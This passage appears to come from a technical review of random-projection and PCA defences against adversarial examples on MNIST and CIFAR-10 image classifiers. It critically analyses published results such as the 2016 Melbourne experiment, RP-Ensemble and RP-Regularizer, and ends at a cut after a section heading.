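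Carbone and colleagues give the size of a projection as the side of a square image, so their smallest MNIST projections, 8 × 8, have the 64 dimensions used in the table, and their largest, 20 × 20, have 400. They tested ensembles of 6, 9, 12 and 15 members at each of four sizes. Only the ensembles with 6, 9 or 12 members of 64 dimensions each use fewer than 784 dimensions in total. For the other thirteen ensembles, $A\delta=\eta$ generally has no solution, so an attacker cannot choose every member's perturbation independently.

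The attacker does not have to control every member, so the steep rise near $pk=d$ is a weaker argument for using more members than it appears. In the ensemble of twelve, controlling seven requires a relative length of only about 1.16, and the perturbation is effectively noise to the other five. If the ensemble sums probabilities, its prediction can change at an even shorter length when the fooled members are very confident.

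The calculation assumes that the wanted perturbations are independent of the matrices. This holds only roughly for trained networks, because each member learned from images projected by its own matrix. The dependence can help the attacker. Suppose a single change $v$ to the pixels, such as closing the gaps in a 3 to make it look like an 8, would push every member towards the same wrong label. Then $\eta_j=R_jv$ for every $j$, and the shortest solution is no longer than $v$ however many members there are. Attacks that follow the gradient of the whole ensemble can find such shared directions without solving for each member separately.

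### The contrast with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) does discard off-surface directions, at least for a flat surface. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the training images vary most and keeps the first $K$. On MNIST, 86 components retain 90% of the variance of the images, while a perturbation spread evenly over all 784 directions keeps only 11% of its squared length, or a third of its length. Unlike a random projection, PCA therefore shrinks such a perturbation relative to the images. It also never lengthens a perturbation, because the rows of its matrix are perpendicular and of unit length, so an attacker who knows the matrix can't use it to amplify one.

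Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a defence on this basis in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017). They reported that it halved the success rate of a range of attacks, including white-box attacks, and reduced the classifiers' performance by 0.5 to 2%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the defence on MNIST with 26 values of $K$ between 9 and 784. They used a fully connected network because PCA destroys the spatial layout that convolutional networks rely on. The version with 25 components was the hardest for an attacker with full knowledge to fool, and needed nearly three times as much distortion as the version with all 784. Reducing the dimension therefore helped the fully connected network, but almost any undefended convolutional network was still more robust, and also more accurate.

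PCA destroys an image's spatial layout and removes the off-surface directions. One variant separates these effects by using PCA to map each image to the reduced space and then back to pixels, so that a convolutional network can read it. That network was no more robust than one trained on the original images. Evidently, successful attacks existed within the leading components, where the images themselves vary, and removing the other directions did not prevent them. A random projection also destroys the spatial layout but does not remove the off-surface directions.

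Carlini and Wagner also examined using PCA to detect adversarial images, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found to have unusual weight on the last principal components. On MNIST, this was because the border pixels are nearly always zero in real digits and slightly above zero in attacked ones. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could escape detection by changing only the leading components.

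*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) uses PCA to detect adversarial examples, analysing the principal components of each image separately, and reports a 93.36% success rate. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that dimensionality reduction discards detail that an image classifier needs. It instead applies the idea to recognising inputs that do not belong to a single known class, which requires less detail, and reports high robustness to white-box attacks.

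## The 2016 Melbourne experiment: one network and ten networks on projected digits

In 2016 Nguyen, Erfani and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published *Training Robust Models Using Random Projection*, an early test of random projections as a defence against adversarial examples. They compared one network trained on ten random projections of the MNIST digits with ten networks trained on one projection each. The projections kept all 784 dimensions. A square random matrix is almost certainly invertible and so removes no directions, so a loss of spare dimensions cannot explain any gain in robustness.

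Nguyen and colleagues were also trying to reduce overfitting, in which a network with millions of weights fits accidental details of its training images. They proposed random projection as a regulariser, a method that discourages overfitting. Two common regularisers are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step.

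### One set of weights for every projection

The matrices follow a construction from Achlioptas's *Database-friendly Random Projections*. Each entry is $\sqrt3$ times a random number that equals 1 with probability 1/6, −1 with probability 1/6 and 0 with probability 2/3. Achlioptas explains that each projected value can be computed by discarding a random two thirds of the original values, splitting the rest into two groups, and subtracting one group's sum from the other's. For an MNIST digit, each projected value therefore depends on the difference in total brightness between about 131 random pixels and about 131 others.

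When divided by $\sqrt{784}=28$, such a matrix preserves the squared length of a vector fixed in advance with a typical error of 5%. A Gaussian matrix of the same size does about as well. Mackenzie (2025), in *Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction*, goes through the proof that these sparse matrices satisfy the Johnson-Lindenstrauss guarantee. The Melbourne paper prints the guarantee with both inequality signs reversed, evidently by mistake.

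Nguyen and colleagues drew the matrices once, before training, and made the first one the identity, so that one version of the data was always the original. They then trained a single network on all the versions together. To classify a new image, the network processes every projection of it and averages the outputs. With $p$ projections $R_1,\dots,R_p$ and one set of weights $W$, the prediction is

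$$f_{\mathrm{RP}}(x)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}f(R_ix;\,W),\qquad R_1=I.$$

A 3 projected with one matrix could land close to an 8 projected with another. To keep the projected versions apart, the researchers added a 785th input, the index feature, with the value $i/p$ for the $i$-th version.

The comparison model, Ensemble(10), used the same kind of data but trained a separate network on each version, with no shared weights. One network learned from the original images and the other nine from projections. Ensemble(10) is more similar to RP-Ensemble than the single network is, though its members worked in the full number of dimensions.

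All the networks were fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives every value from the previous layer. The first layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $A$. For a projected image $R_ix$, this gives $AR_ix$, which an ordinary network could compute from the pixels $x$ with first-layer weights $AR_i$. Since $R_i$ is invertible, a member of Ensemble(10) can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary network, and projection affects only which of them it learns. The shared network is more constrained because it must use the same $A$ in all ten products $AR_1,\dots,AR_{10}$.

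The constraint improved accuracy on clean digits. Averaged over several network sizes, the test error was about 1.75% without regularisation and about 1.4% with either dropout or the shared network. Combining the two reduced it to just below 1.2%, while Ensemble(10) did no better than a single unregularised network. Training took about three times as long as ordinary training with ten projections, and about five times as long with twenty. The shared network settled after 25 passes through the training data, compared with more than 150 for dropout, but each of its passes included ten or twenty versions of every image.

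### Noise computed on another network

The attack took a single step along the loss gradient, scaled relative to the image:

$$\delta=\lambda\,\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\nabla_xL\|_2}\,\nabla_xL .$$

The attack resembles FGSM without the sign function. The noise level $\lambda$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's length. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used the same measure in *DeepFool*, where white-box perturbations averaging 11% of the image's length fooled a fully connected MNIST network, and perturbations averaging 20% fooled a convolutional one. Noise levels of 10% and 20% are therefore large enough for a good attack to do serious damage, but a single gradient step is a fairly poor attack, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also point out.

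Nguyen and colleagues computed the perturbations on Net-1, which had two hidden layers of 800 units and was trained with dropout on 30,000 MNIST images. They then tried the altered test images on Net-2, which had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained on the other 30,000. The attacker used no information about Net-2, so this was a transfer attack.

As a control for random noise, the researchers also shuffled the entries of each perturbation among the pixels, which preserved its length but changed its direction, and averaged the error over ten shuffles. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test digits that each version of Net-2 mislabelled, with Net-1 for comparison.

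| Network | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20%, shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Net-1, attacked directly | 1.94 | 9.15 | 29.62 | 75.50 | 2.16 |
| Net-2, no regularisation | 2.68 | 6.69 | 17.58 | 54.40 | 2.91 |
| Net-2, weight decay | 2.56 | 6.34 | 15.40 | 49.48 | 2.69 |
| Net-2, dropout | 2.11 | 5.11 | 15.59 | 42.55 | 2.21 |
| Ensemble(10) | 2.59 | 6.42 | 12.71 | 50.73 | 2.43 |
| Shared network, 10 projections | 2.12 | 4.62 | 9.81 | 32.80 | 2.28 |
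| Shared network, 20 projections | 2.07 | 4.40 | 9.02 | 30.38 | 2.20 |

The shared network did best at every level of adversarial noise. It still mislabelled almost a third of the digits at 20% noise, and doubling the number of projections helped only slightly.

### What separate networks gained

At 20% noise, ten projections with shared weights lowered the error by 21.60 percentage points from the unregularised 54.40%. Ten separate networks, Ensemble(10), lowered it by 3.67 points, about a sixth as much. Dropout on a single network without projections lowered it by 11.85 points. The researchers attribute Ensemble(10)'s small improvement to overfitting, since each of its networks still trains on no more data than an ordinary network.

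At 10% noise, however, the separate networks gained 4.87 points, 63% of the shared network's 7.77-point gain. At 5% they achieved only 13% of its gain. Sharing the weights therefore accounted for most of the gain at 5% and 20% noise, but not at 10%. The 10% result is hard to fit into a pattern, and the paper does not report repeated training runs that would show how much these figures vary by chance.

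Nguyen and colleagues expected projection to help because it changes the direction of the adversarial noise. If projection had made the perturbations as harmless as the shuffled noise, Ensemble(10) would have mislabelled about 2.4% of the digits at the 20% level, since nine of its ten members received only projected images. It actually mislabelled 50.73%. Only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the images becomes noise under projection, and that part can't have caused much of the damage here.

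Taking a vote among different models doesn't help much on its own either. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) combined five kinds of classifier trained on MNIST: a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Adversarial examples computed on the logistic regression model alone fooled the majority vote 44.14% of the time.

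The shared network's advantage is more difficult to interpret. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed that for a small perturbation of $L_2$ length $\epsilon$, computed on one network and tried on another, the loss of the second network rises by approximately

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_xL\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\nabla_xL$ is the second network's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. Weight sharing could have reduced either factor. A shorter gradient would be a real gain in robustness, because a white-box attacker would also achieve less with the same budget. A wider angle would help only against attacks computed on other networks.

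An experiment by Demontis and colleagues gives some reason to expect the shared network to have smaller gradients. They trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of several types of classifier to tell MNIST 8s from 9s. Within each type, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attacks. The shared network behaved like a strongly regularised one on clean digits, so smaller gradients may have made it more robust too. But the Melbourne paper reports neither the gradients nor a white-box attack on the defended network, so we can't tell how much of the 21.60-point gain would remain under such an attack.

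It is also unclear how much of the gain came from random projection itself. The paper does not test an ensemble of ten ordinary networks trained on the original images from different starting weights, which would have shown the effect of averaging without projection. It also does not test a single network trained on ten noisy or slightly shifted copies of each digit, which would have shown whether projection works better than more familiar ways to enlarge a training set.

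### Images of nothing

The researchers ran a second test with fooling images, which look like no recognisable object but are classified by a network with great confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had produced such images by evolutionary search. In the simplest version, they started from random pixels, altered some at random, and kept an altered image whenever it raised the network's confidence in some class. Within 50 rounds they had images that an MNIST network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. Some images they evolved with a more structured method also fooled a second network, while others fooled only the network used to evolve them.

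The Melbourne group used a similar search on Net-1 to make 100 fooling images for each digit, all of which Net-1 classified with 100% confidence. They then tested the versions of Net-2 on these 1,000 images. The table gives the percentage that each version classified with high confidence.

| Network | At least 99% confident | At least 90% confident |
|---|---:|---:|
| No regularisation | 88.1 | 90.1 |
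| Weight decay | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Dropout | 78.5 | 87.1 |
| Ensemble(10) | 45.5 | 73.5 |
| Shared network, 10 projections | 13.5 | 26.0 |
| Shared network, 20 projections | 1.9 | 10.8 |

Separate networks appear to do much better here than they did against adversarial noise, but the 99% threshold favours any model that averages its outputs. If nine of ten outputs give a class a probability of 100% and the tenth gives it 89%, the average is 98.9%, just below the threshold. At the 90% threshold, where one slightly lower output makes no difference, Ensemble(10)'s improvement shrinks from 42.6 points to 16.6. The shared network with ten projections still improves by 64.1 points, too much for one low output to explain. The paper gives no matching figures for real digits, so part of the improvement could come from the network being less confident about everything.

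### Forests and boosted trees

The largest improvements against adversarial noise came from classifiers that are not neural networks. A decision tree classifies an image by repeatedly checking whether one input value exceeds a threshold. A random forest combines many trees grown separately with some randomness, and a gradient boosting machine adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The Melbourne group trained both on the second half of MNIST, with 500 trees each, and attacked them with the same images computed on Net-1.

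At 20% noise the random forest mislabelled 68.03% of the digits and the boosting machine 76.8%. Training with ten projections reduced these errors to 17.04% and 22.68%. Error on clean digits rose a little for the forest, from 3.49% to 4.87%, and fell slightly for the boosting machine.

These figures reflect the behaviour of trees on MNIST more than the effect of projection. Noise of only 1% raised the boosting machine's error from 3.13% to 39.6%, although it hardly affected any of the neural networks. Demontis and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined their own random forests. The background of an MNIST digit is exactly zero, and training often places thresholds just above that. One tree decided between an 8 and a 9 by testing whether one pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack changed the tree's prediction by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An $L_2$ gradient attack changes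 nearly every pixel a little, so it crosses many such thresholds at once. Their forests were much more robust on Android app data, where the attack could change only a few features.

Projection happens to remove this weakness. Each projected value combines about 260 pixels, so it is rarely exactly zero and a small change seldom carries it over a threshold. That would explain why a single projection produced most of the gain. With one projection, the forest's error at 20% noise was 21.63% and the boosting machine's was 25.7%, and nine more projections lowered these by only three to five points. The researchers didn't repeat the shuffled-noise control on the trees. It would have been useful, because random noise may also cross thresholds so close to zero. Transfer to trees also occurs with other attacks. Papernot and colleagues found that an MNIST decision tree misclassified between 47.20%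 and 89.29% of adversarial examples, depending on the model used to compute them.

### An attacker without projections

Nguyen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could obtain similar data but did not know the defended model's weights or training set. Under this assumption, they described random projection as a way to obfuscate the training data. The attacker they tested was even weaker, because Net-1 used no projections. They didn't test a grey-box attack, in which perturbations are computed on another shared network with its own matrices. Later defences relied more explicitly on keeping the projections secret.

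A white-box attacker would have no technical difficulty with the shared network, since each projection is a fixed matrix multiplication. The gradient of its averaged output for any one class is

$$\nabla_xf_{\mathrm{RP}}(x)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}R_i^{\top}\nabla f(R_ix;\,W),$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient with respect to the network's own inputs. Computing it takes one backward pass for each projection. The error of 32.80% at 20% noise therefore applies to an attacker who knew neither the matrices nor that the defence used any.

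### The difficulty with convolutional networks

The researchers used only fully connected networks and expected trouble with convolutional ones, which were already standard for images. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image to detect the same local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same part of an object. After a random projection, each value mixes pixels from all over the image, and neighbouring values are no more related than distant ones. Losing this local structure doesn't affect a fully connected layer, because it takes no account of which pixels are neighbours.

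They suggested either designing a random projection that keeps nearby values correlated, or leaving the image alone and inserting the projection deeper in the network, between the convolutional and fully connected layers. Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, later tried something similar to the first idea by building random projections into the convolutional filters. Carbone and colleagues, who do not cite the Melbourne paper, instead trained separate convolutional networks directly on low-dimensional projections. Their ensembles' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62–68%, compared with 76.52% for the baseline network, a loss consistent with the Melbourne group's fears.

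## RP-Ensemble (2021): separate networks on low-dimensional projections

RP-Ensemble combines networks that share no weights, the arrangement that helped least against strong adversarial noise in the Melbourne experiment. Unlike the Melbourne networks, its members receive images projected into far fewer dimensions. According to the geometric argument, this should leave an attacker fewer directions off the data surface. Carbone and colleagues tested RP-Ensemble and its companion method, RP-Regularizer, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both methods labelled many more adversarial examples correctly than the baseline network. But the researchers generated all of those examples by attacking the baseline network, which also has a vote in RP-Ensemble, and on CIFAR-10 most of the improvement seems to come from the other networks outvoting it.

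### Building the ensemble

The method starts from a network $g$ that someone has already trained on ordinary images, and proceeds in four steps.

1. Draw $p$ Gaussian projection matrices $R_1,\dots,R_p$, each with $k$ rows and $d$ columns.
2. Multiply every training image by every matrix. With the $n$ images as the rows of a matrix $X$, the $j$-th projected training set is $XR_j^{\top}$, which has $n$ rows and $k$ columns.
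3. Train a new network on each projected set. It has the same layers as $g$, except that the first layer takes the smaller input.
4. To classify an image $x$, run each member on its own projection of $x$, run $g$ on $x$ itself, and choose the class with the largest total probability, as in the voting formula given earlier.

Carbone and colleagues describe this as a fine-tuning technique, although the weights of $g$ never change. The owner of a trained network could therefore add members trained on random projections without retraining the original network.

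The doctoral thesis *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks’ Predictions under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, 2022) restates both methods and adds that each member's index is also the random seed used to generate its projection matrix. If the numbering always starts at the same value, an ensemble of fifteen contains the ensemble of six. The trend across ensemble sizes would then be smoother than if each ensemble used newly drawn matrices.

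### What a projection size of 8 means

The researchers list projection sizes of 8, 12, 16 and 20 for MNIST and 4 and 8 for CIFAR-10. These are almost certainly the side lengths of square grids, so a size of 8 means an 8 × 8 grid, or $k=64$ dimensions in their notation, rather than $k=8$. One of their figures shows "25 × 25 projections" of MNIST digits, and 25 is also the largest projection size they list for RP-Regularizer. The architecture also supports this reading. Carbone's thesis describes the MNIST network as two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. A 3 × 3 filter needs a two-dimensional input, and 8, 12 or 20 values can't form a square grid.

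The MNIST members therefore receive between 64 and 400 values, or 8% to 51% of the original 784. For CIFAR-10, it is unclear whether the grid has one value at each position or three, as in a colour image, so a size of 4 means either 16 or 48 values, and a size of 8 means 64 or 192. The CIFAR-10 members therefore receive at most about 6% of the original 3,072 values.

Arranging the values in a grid doesn't restore the spatial structure that projection destroys, so the convolutional filters have no local patterns to find.

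### Results on MNIST

The baseline network labelled 99.13% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Carbone and colleagues attacked it with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the $L_\infty$ Carlini-Wagner attack, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.3. They then gave the altered digits to sixteen versions of RP-Ensemble. They classify the attacks as white-box, which is correct for the baseline, but for RP-Ensemble these are transferred attacks, because the attacker uses no information about the networks trained on the projections.

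The table gives the percentage of digits labelled correctly by the baseline and by the four ensembles at the extremes of the tested range.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 99.13 | 5.91 | 0.71 | 34.83 | 28.96 |
| 6 projections, 8 × 8 | 97.66 | 59.71 | 53.68 | 93.94 | 92.12 |
| 15 projections, 8 × 8 | 97.47 | 64.82 | 60.30 | 94.62 | 93.12 |
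| 6 projections, 20 × 20 | 98.49 | 54.37 | 50.02 | 96.51 | 94.89 |
| 15 projections, 20 × 20 | 98.40 | 57.91 | 55.57 | 96.80 | 95.29 |

Six projections gave most of the gain. Increasing the number from six to fifteen raised accuracy under PGD by another 5.5 to 7.8 points, depending on the projection size, and hardly affected clean accuracy.

Smaller projections did better against FGSM and PGD, which use the whole perturbation budget. Their advantage was about five to seven points in ensembles of fifteen networks. Larger projections did better against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, whose small perturbations lowered the ensembles' accuracy by only 1.6 to 5.5 points. Under these two attacks, the projection sizes ranked mostly as they did on clean accuracy.

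The codimension argument predicts the direction of that advantage, but there is another possible explanation. A member that receives 64 values may learn a function less like the baseline's than a member that receives 400 does, and so respond to different perturbations. A transferred attack can't distinguish between the two explanations. The order could even reverse against an attacker who knows the matrices, because a lower-dimensional projection stretches a well-chosen perturbation more.

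DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were also weak attacks as run here. PGD fooled the baseline on more than 99% of the digits within the 0.3 limit, so perturbations of that size that fool it exist for nearly every digit. Yet the baseline still correctly labelled 34.83% of the digits perturbed by DeepFool and 28.96% of those perturbed by Carlini-Wagner, even though both attacks targeted it directly.

### One attacked vote among many

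The baseline is one of the $p+1$ voters, so an attack on it always affects one vote, and each extra member reduces that vote's weight. The expected result is simple to calculate if the attack affects no other vote.

A network's margin is the probability it gives to the correct class minus the probability it gives to the wrong class that the attack favours. The baseline's margin is close to +1 on a clean image that it labels confidently, and can be close to −1 after a successful attack. The correct class wins when the baseline's margin plus the sum of the members' margins is positive, so the members' average margin has to exceed about $-1/p$ on the clean image and $+1/p$ on the attacked one. If the perturbation has no effect on the members, the attack can change the outcome only for images whose average margin lies between those two values. This range narrows as $p$ grows, so the gap between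 clean and attacked accuracy should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern closely. The baseline was 76.52% accurate on clean images and 0.00% accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the ensembles' accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Ensemble | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | Gap | Gap × voters |
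|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 projections, 4 × 4 | 67.93 | 48.48 | 19.45 | 78 |
| 6 projections, 4 × 4 | 64.59 | 53.78 | 10.81 | 76 |
| 9 projections, 4 × 4 | 63.15 | 55.48 | 7.67 | 77 |
| 12 projections, 4 × 4 | 61.93 | 56.07 | 5.86 | 76 |
| 3 projections, 8 × 8 | 67.66 | 53.61 | 14.05 | 56 |
| 6 projections, 8 × 8 | 64.83 | 57.21 | 7.62 | 53 |
| 9 projections, 8 × 8 | 63.36 | 58.03 | 5.33 | 53 |
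| 12 projections, 8 × 8 | 62.99 | 58.75 | 4.24 | 55 |

For each projection size, the gap multiplied by the number of voters is almost constant, so dilution of the attacked vote is enough to explain how the gap changes with $p$.

It also explains why clean accuracy falls as the ensemble grows, when adding voters normally helps. The baseline is the most accurate voter on clean images, and every new member reduces its share of the vote. As the ensemble grows, the midpoint between clean and attacked accuracy stays between 58% and 59.5% for the 4 × 4 projections and close to 61% for the 8 × 8 ones. The projected members alone would probably score about that much on both clean and attacked images, with the baseline's vote raising clean accuracy and lowering attacked accuracy. If so, the best result, 58.75% under Carlini-Wagner, mainly measures how well the members classify ordinary images. Carbone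 and colleagues do not report the members' accuracy without the baseline, which would show whether this is right.

DeepFool's perturbations did less damage. The ensembles scored between 58.52% and 61.00% on them, compared with 39.77% for the baseline. Adding members barely changed these scores, because the loss of clean accuracy roughly offset the benefit of diluting the attacked vote.

On MNIST, FGSM and PGD clearly affected the projected members. With 8 × 8 projections, the gap between clean and PGD accuracy fell only from 43.98 points with six members to 37.17 with fifteen. In the larger ensemble, the baseline's single vote can reverse the result only when the members' average margin is below about 0.07, so most of the ensemble's errors probably came from the members themselves.

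Those errors could come from adversarial directions that the members share with the baseline, or just from the size of the perturbation. A change of 0.3 to every pixel has a Euclidean length of 8.4, before any clipping to valid pixel values, and a random projection preserves that length on average. Carbone and colleagues did not run a random-noise control like the shuffled perturbations in the Melbourne experiment, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

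Carbone and colleagues report no FGSM or PGD results for CIFAR-10 and do not explain the omission. These two attacks hurt RP-Ensemble most on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 experiments cover only the two easier attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The perturbation limit may have been the reason. It was 0.3 on both datasets, more than nine times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD would have used the full 0.3 and altered the photographs very visibly, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner normally stop much sooner. Running FGSM and PGD at 8/255 would have avoided this problem.

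### Networks trained on stored attacks

Carbone and colleagues also compared RP-Ensemble with adversarially trained networks. For each attack, they computed perturbed versions of the training images on the baseline and stored them for adversarial training. Carbone's thesis describes the general procedure as adding examples computed on the original model to the training set of a new model with the same architecture. The new model is therefore never trained on attacks against itself, unlike in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which computes new perturbations against the current weights at every step.

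The resulting MNIST networks had these accuracies, in per cent, on the test examples computed on the baseline:

| Attack used in training | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 98.91 | 32.55 | 96.08 | 95.82 |
| PGD | 44.60 | 99.02 | 98.34 | 97.19 |
| DeepFool | 23.11 | 35.55 | 99.20 | 95.70 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 14.74 | 3.85 | 94.63 | 99.06 |

Each network did very well on the attack it had trained on, but much worse on FGSM or PGD if it had not trained on that attack. Carbone and colleagues conclude that adversarial training overfits to the chosen attack, whereas RP-Ensemble keeps its robustness across attacks. The conclusion is fair for networks trained on stored examples, but the PGD-trained network shows why it doesn't extend to adversarial training in general. That network labelled 99.02% of the PGD examples correctly but only 44.60% of the FGSM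 examples. A network that resisted every perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel would also resist FGSM's, which stay within that limit. This one had apparently learned to recognise the particular changes that PGD makes when it attacks the baseline.

The same table contains the best evidence that projection helps. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples mostly have small perturbations, so the networks trained on them are the closest thing in the study to a second ordinary network. They scored 14.74% and 23.11% under FGSM and 3.85% and 35.55% under PGD, while every version of RP-Ensemble scored above 54% under FGSM and above 50% under PGD. Projected members seem to respond less like the baseline than a retrained network does. However, the comparison is uneven because it compares one network with an ensemble of seven to sixteen. A fair control would combine the baseline with the same number of networks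 trained separately on unprojected digits.

RP-Ensemble's range of 54% to 65% under FGSM also includes the 59% that Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended network scored on transferred examples. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the networks were different and Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.25 rather than 0.3.

RP-Ensemble had no advantage against the small perturbations on MNIST. The DeepFool-trained network scored 95.70% on Carlini-Wagner examples and the Carlini-Wagner-trained network scored 94.63% on DeepFool examples, about the same as the ensembles.

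On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks scored highest in every comparison, by at least 15 points. The network trained on DeepFool examples scored 83.16% on clean images, 83.01% on DeepFool examples and 81.67% on Carlini-Wagner examples. The network trained on Carlini-Wagner examples scored slightly higher on all three. Neither showed the overfitting that appeared on MNIST, possibly because both attacks make small changes.

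It is also odd that this training raised clean accuracy nearly seven points above the baseline's 76.52%, because adversarial training normally lowers it. The baseline was weak compared with RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which scores 94.78%, so the stored images probably improved accuracy by serving as extra training data.

### What the ensemble costs to run

The members are independent, so they can train in parallel on separate processors. Carbone and colleagues used a machine with 34 single-core processors, enough to give each of fifteen members its own. They report a training time close to the baseline's, or shorter with few projections. This is elapsed time, but total computation still grows with every member.

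The convolutional work that each member adds depends on the size of its projection. A convolutional layer does the same work at each position of its input, and an 8 × 8 grid has about a twelfth as many positions as a 28 × 28 digit. If the layers keep the size of the grid, fifteen members with 8 × 8 projections need about 1.2 times the baseline's convolutional work in total, while fifteen with 20 × 20 projections need nearly eight times the baseline's.

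Each projection adds little computation. Multiplying a digit by a 64 × 784 matrix takes about 50,000 multiplications, fewer than the second convolutional layer performs at three positions of its grid. However, the ensemble must repeat all the projections and run all $p+1$ networks for every image it classifies. Adversarial training avoids this extra computation because it leaves a single network.

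On MNIST, the projections that required the least additional computation also worked best against FGSM and PGD. This additional computation excludes training the baseline, which must already exist.

### RP-Regularizer

RP-Regularizer trains one network and uses random projections only during training. It minimises $L+\lambda\mathcal R$, where $L$ is the usual training loss, $\mathcal R$ is a penalty based on the gradient of $L$ with respect to the image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Chris Finlay and colleagues had already found that penalising this gradient improves robustness, and shown that one version of the penalty corresponds to a single step of adversarial training.

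The first version of RP-Regularizer measures the gradient at altered copies of the training images. It projects each image $x$ with a random matrix $R$ and then maps the result back to pixel space with the pseudo-inverse $R^{\dagger}$. The restored image $R^{\dagger}Rx$ is the part of $x$ that lies in the row space of $R$. The penalty is the average squared length of the loss gradient at these restored images:

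$$\mathcal R_{v1}=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_R\,\big\|\nabla_xL\big(f(R^{\dagger}Rx),y\big)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The second version measures the gradient at the original image and then projects the gradient:

$$\mathcal R_{v2}=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_R\,\big\|R\,\nabla_xL\big(f(x),y\big)\big\|_2^2 .$$

In both cases the researchers draw new matrices at each training step and average over a small batch of images. For MNIST they used two to eight projections at a time, with sizes from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. The restored digits in $\mathcal R_{v1}$ therefore keep between 29% and 80% of the original squared length on average, and the penalty flattens the loss around degraded copies of the training images.

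The projection in $\mathcal R_{v2}$ has almost no effect. At each step the network's gradient is already fixed when $R$ is drawn, and a Gaussian projection preserves the squared length of a fixed vector on average. The expected value of $\|R\,\nabla_xL\|_2^2$ is therefore exactly $\|\nabla_xL\|_2^2$, the ordinary gradient penalty. A single draw typically differs from this by a relative error of $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 6% to 9% for the MNIST projection sizes, and averaging over several draws reduces the error. The ordinary penalty should therefore provide any benefit that $\mathcal R_{v2}$ does, but Carbone and colleagues did not include it as a comparison.

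On MNIST they tried three values of $\lambda$ with each version. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on adversarial examples computed on the baseline.

| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $\mathcal R_{v1}$ | 0.4 | 97.92 | 62.34 | 38.96 |
| $\mathcal R_{v1}$ | 0.5 | 97.53 | 69.12 | 52.39 |
| $\mathcal R_{v1}$ | 0.6 | 97.80 | 62.78 | 42.61 |
| $\mathcal R_{v2}$ | 0.4 | 97.82 | 63.25 | 42.37 |
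| $\mathcal R_{v2}$ | 0.5 | 98.06 | 60.64 | 36.28 |
| $\mathcal R_{v2}$ | 0.6 | 97.69 | 65.25 | 45.77 |

The best network beat every version of RP-Ensemble against FGSM, but it did not beat the better versions against PGD. Accuracy on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples was between 90% and 95% throughout.

The differences within the table are hard to interpret. The middle value of $\lambda$ gave by far the best result with $\mathcal R_{v1}$ but the worst with $\mathcal R_{v2}$, and at that value the two versions are 16 points apart under PGD. In the thesis, Carbone argues that the two penalties become equivalent, up to a constant factor, when the projections have many dimensions, but the proof relies on the faulty bound discussed earlier. Chance could explain much of the variation, since there are no repeated training runs to show how much two networks with the same settings would differ.

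On CIFAR-10, regularisation reduced clean accuracy from the baseline's 76.52% to 56.51% with $\mathcal R_{v1}$ and 57.10% with $\mathcal R_{v2}$. The regularised networks' accuracy on the attacked images was between 54% and 58%. The $\mathcal R_{v2}$ network did slightly better on DeepFool examples (57.85%) than on clean images, so perturbations designed for the baseline evidently had little effect on it. The researchers used only one projection per step on CIFAR-10 to save computing time, and they suggest that more would have improved the results.

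RP-Regularizer has a better theoretical case than RP-Ensemble for resisting a white-box attack, because a smaller gradient limits the effect of a small perturbation, regardless of who computes it. RP-Regularizer produces a single ordinary network, so the researchers could easily have run the same four attacks on it directly. They report results only for examples transferred from the baseline, so it is unclear whether the penalty made the network robust or just different enough from the baseline that the examples transferred less well.

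### The 2022 thesis

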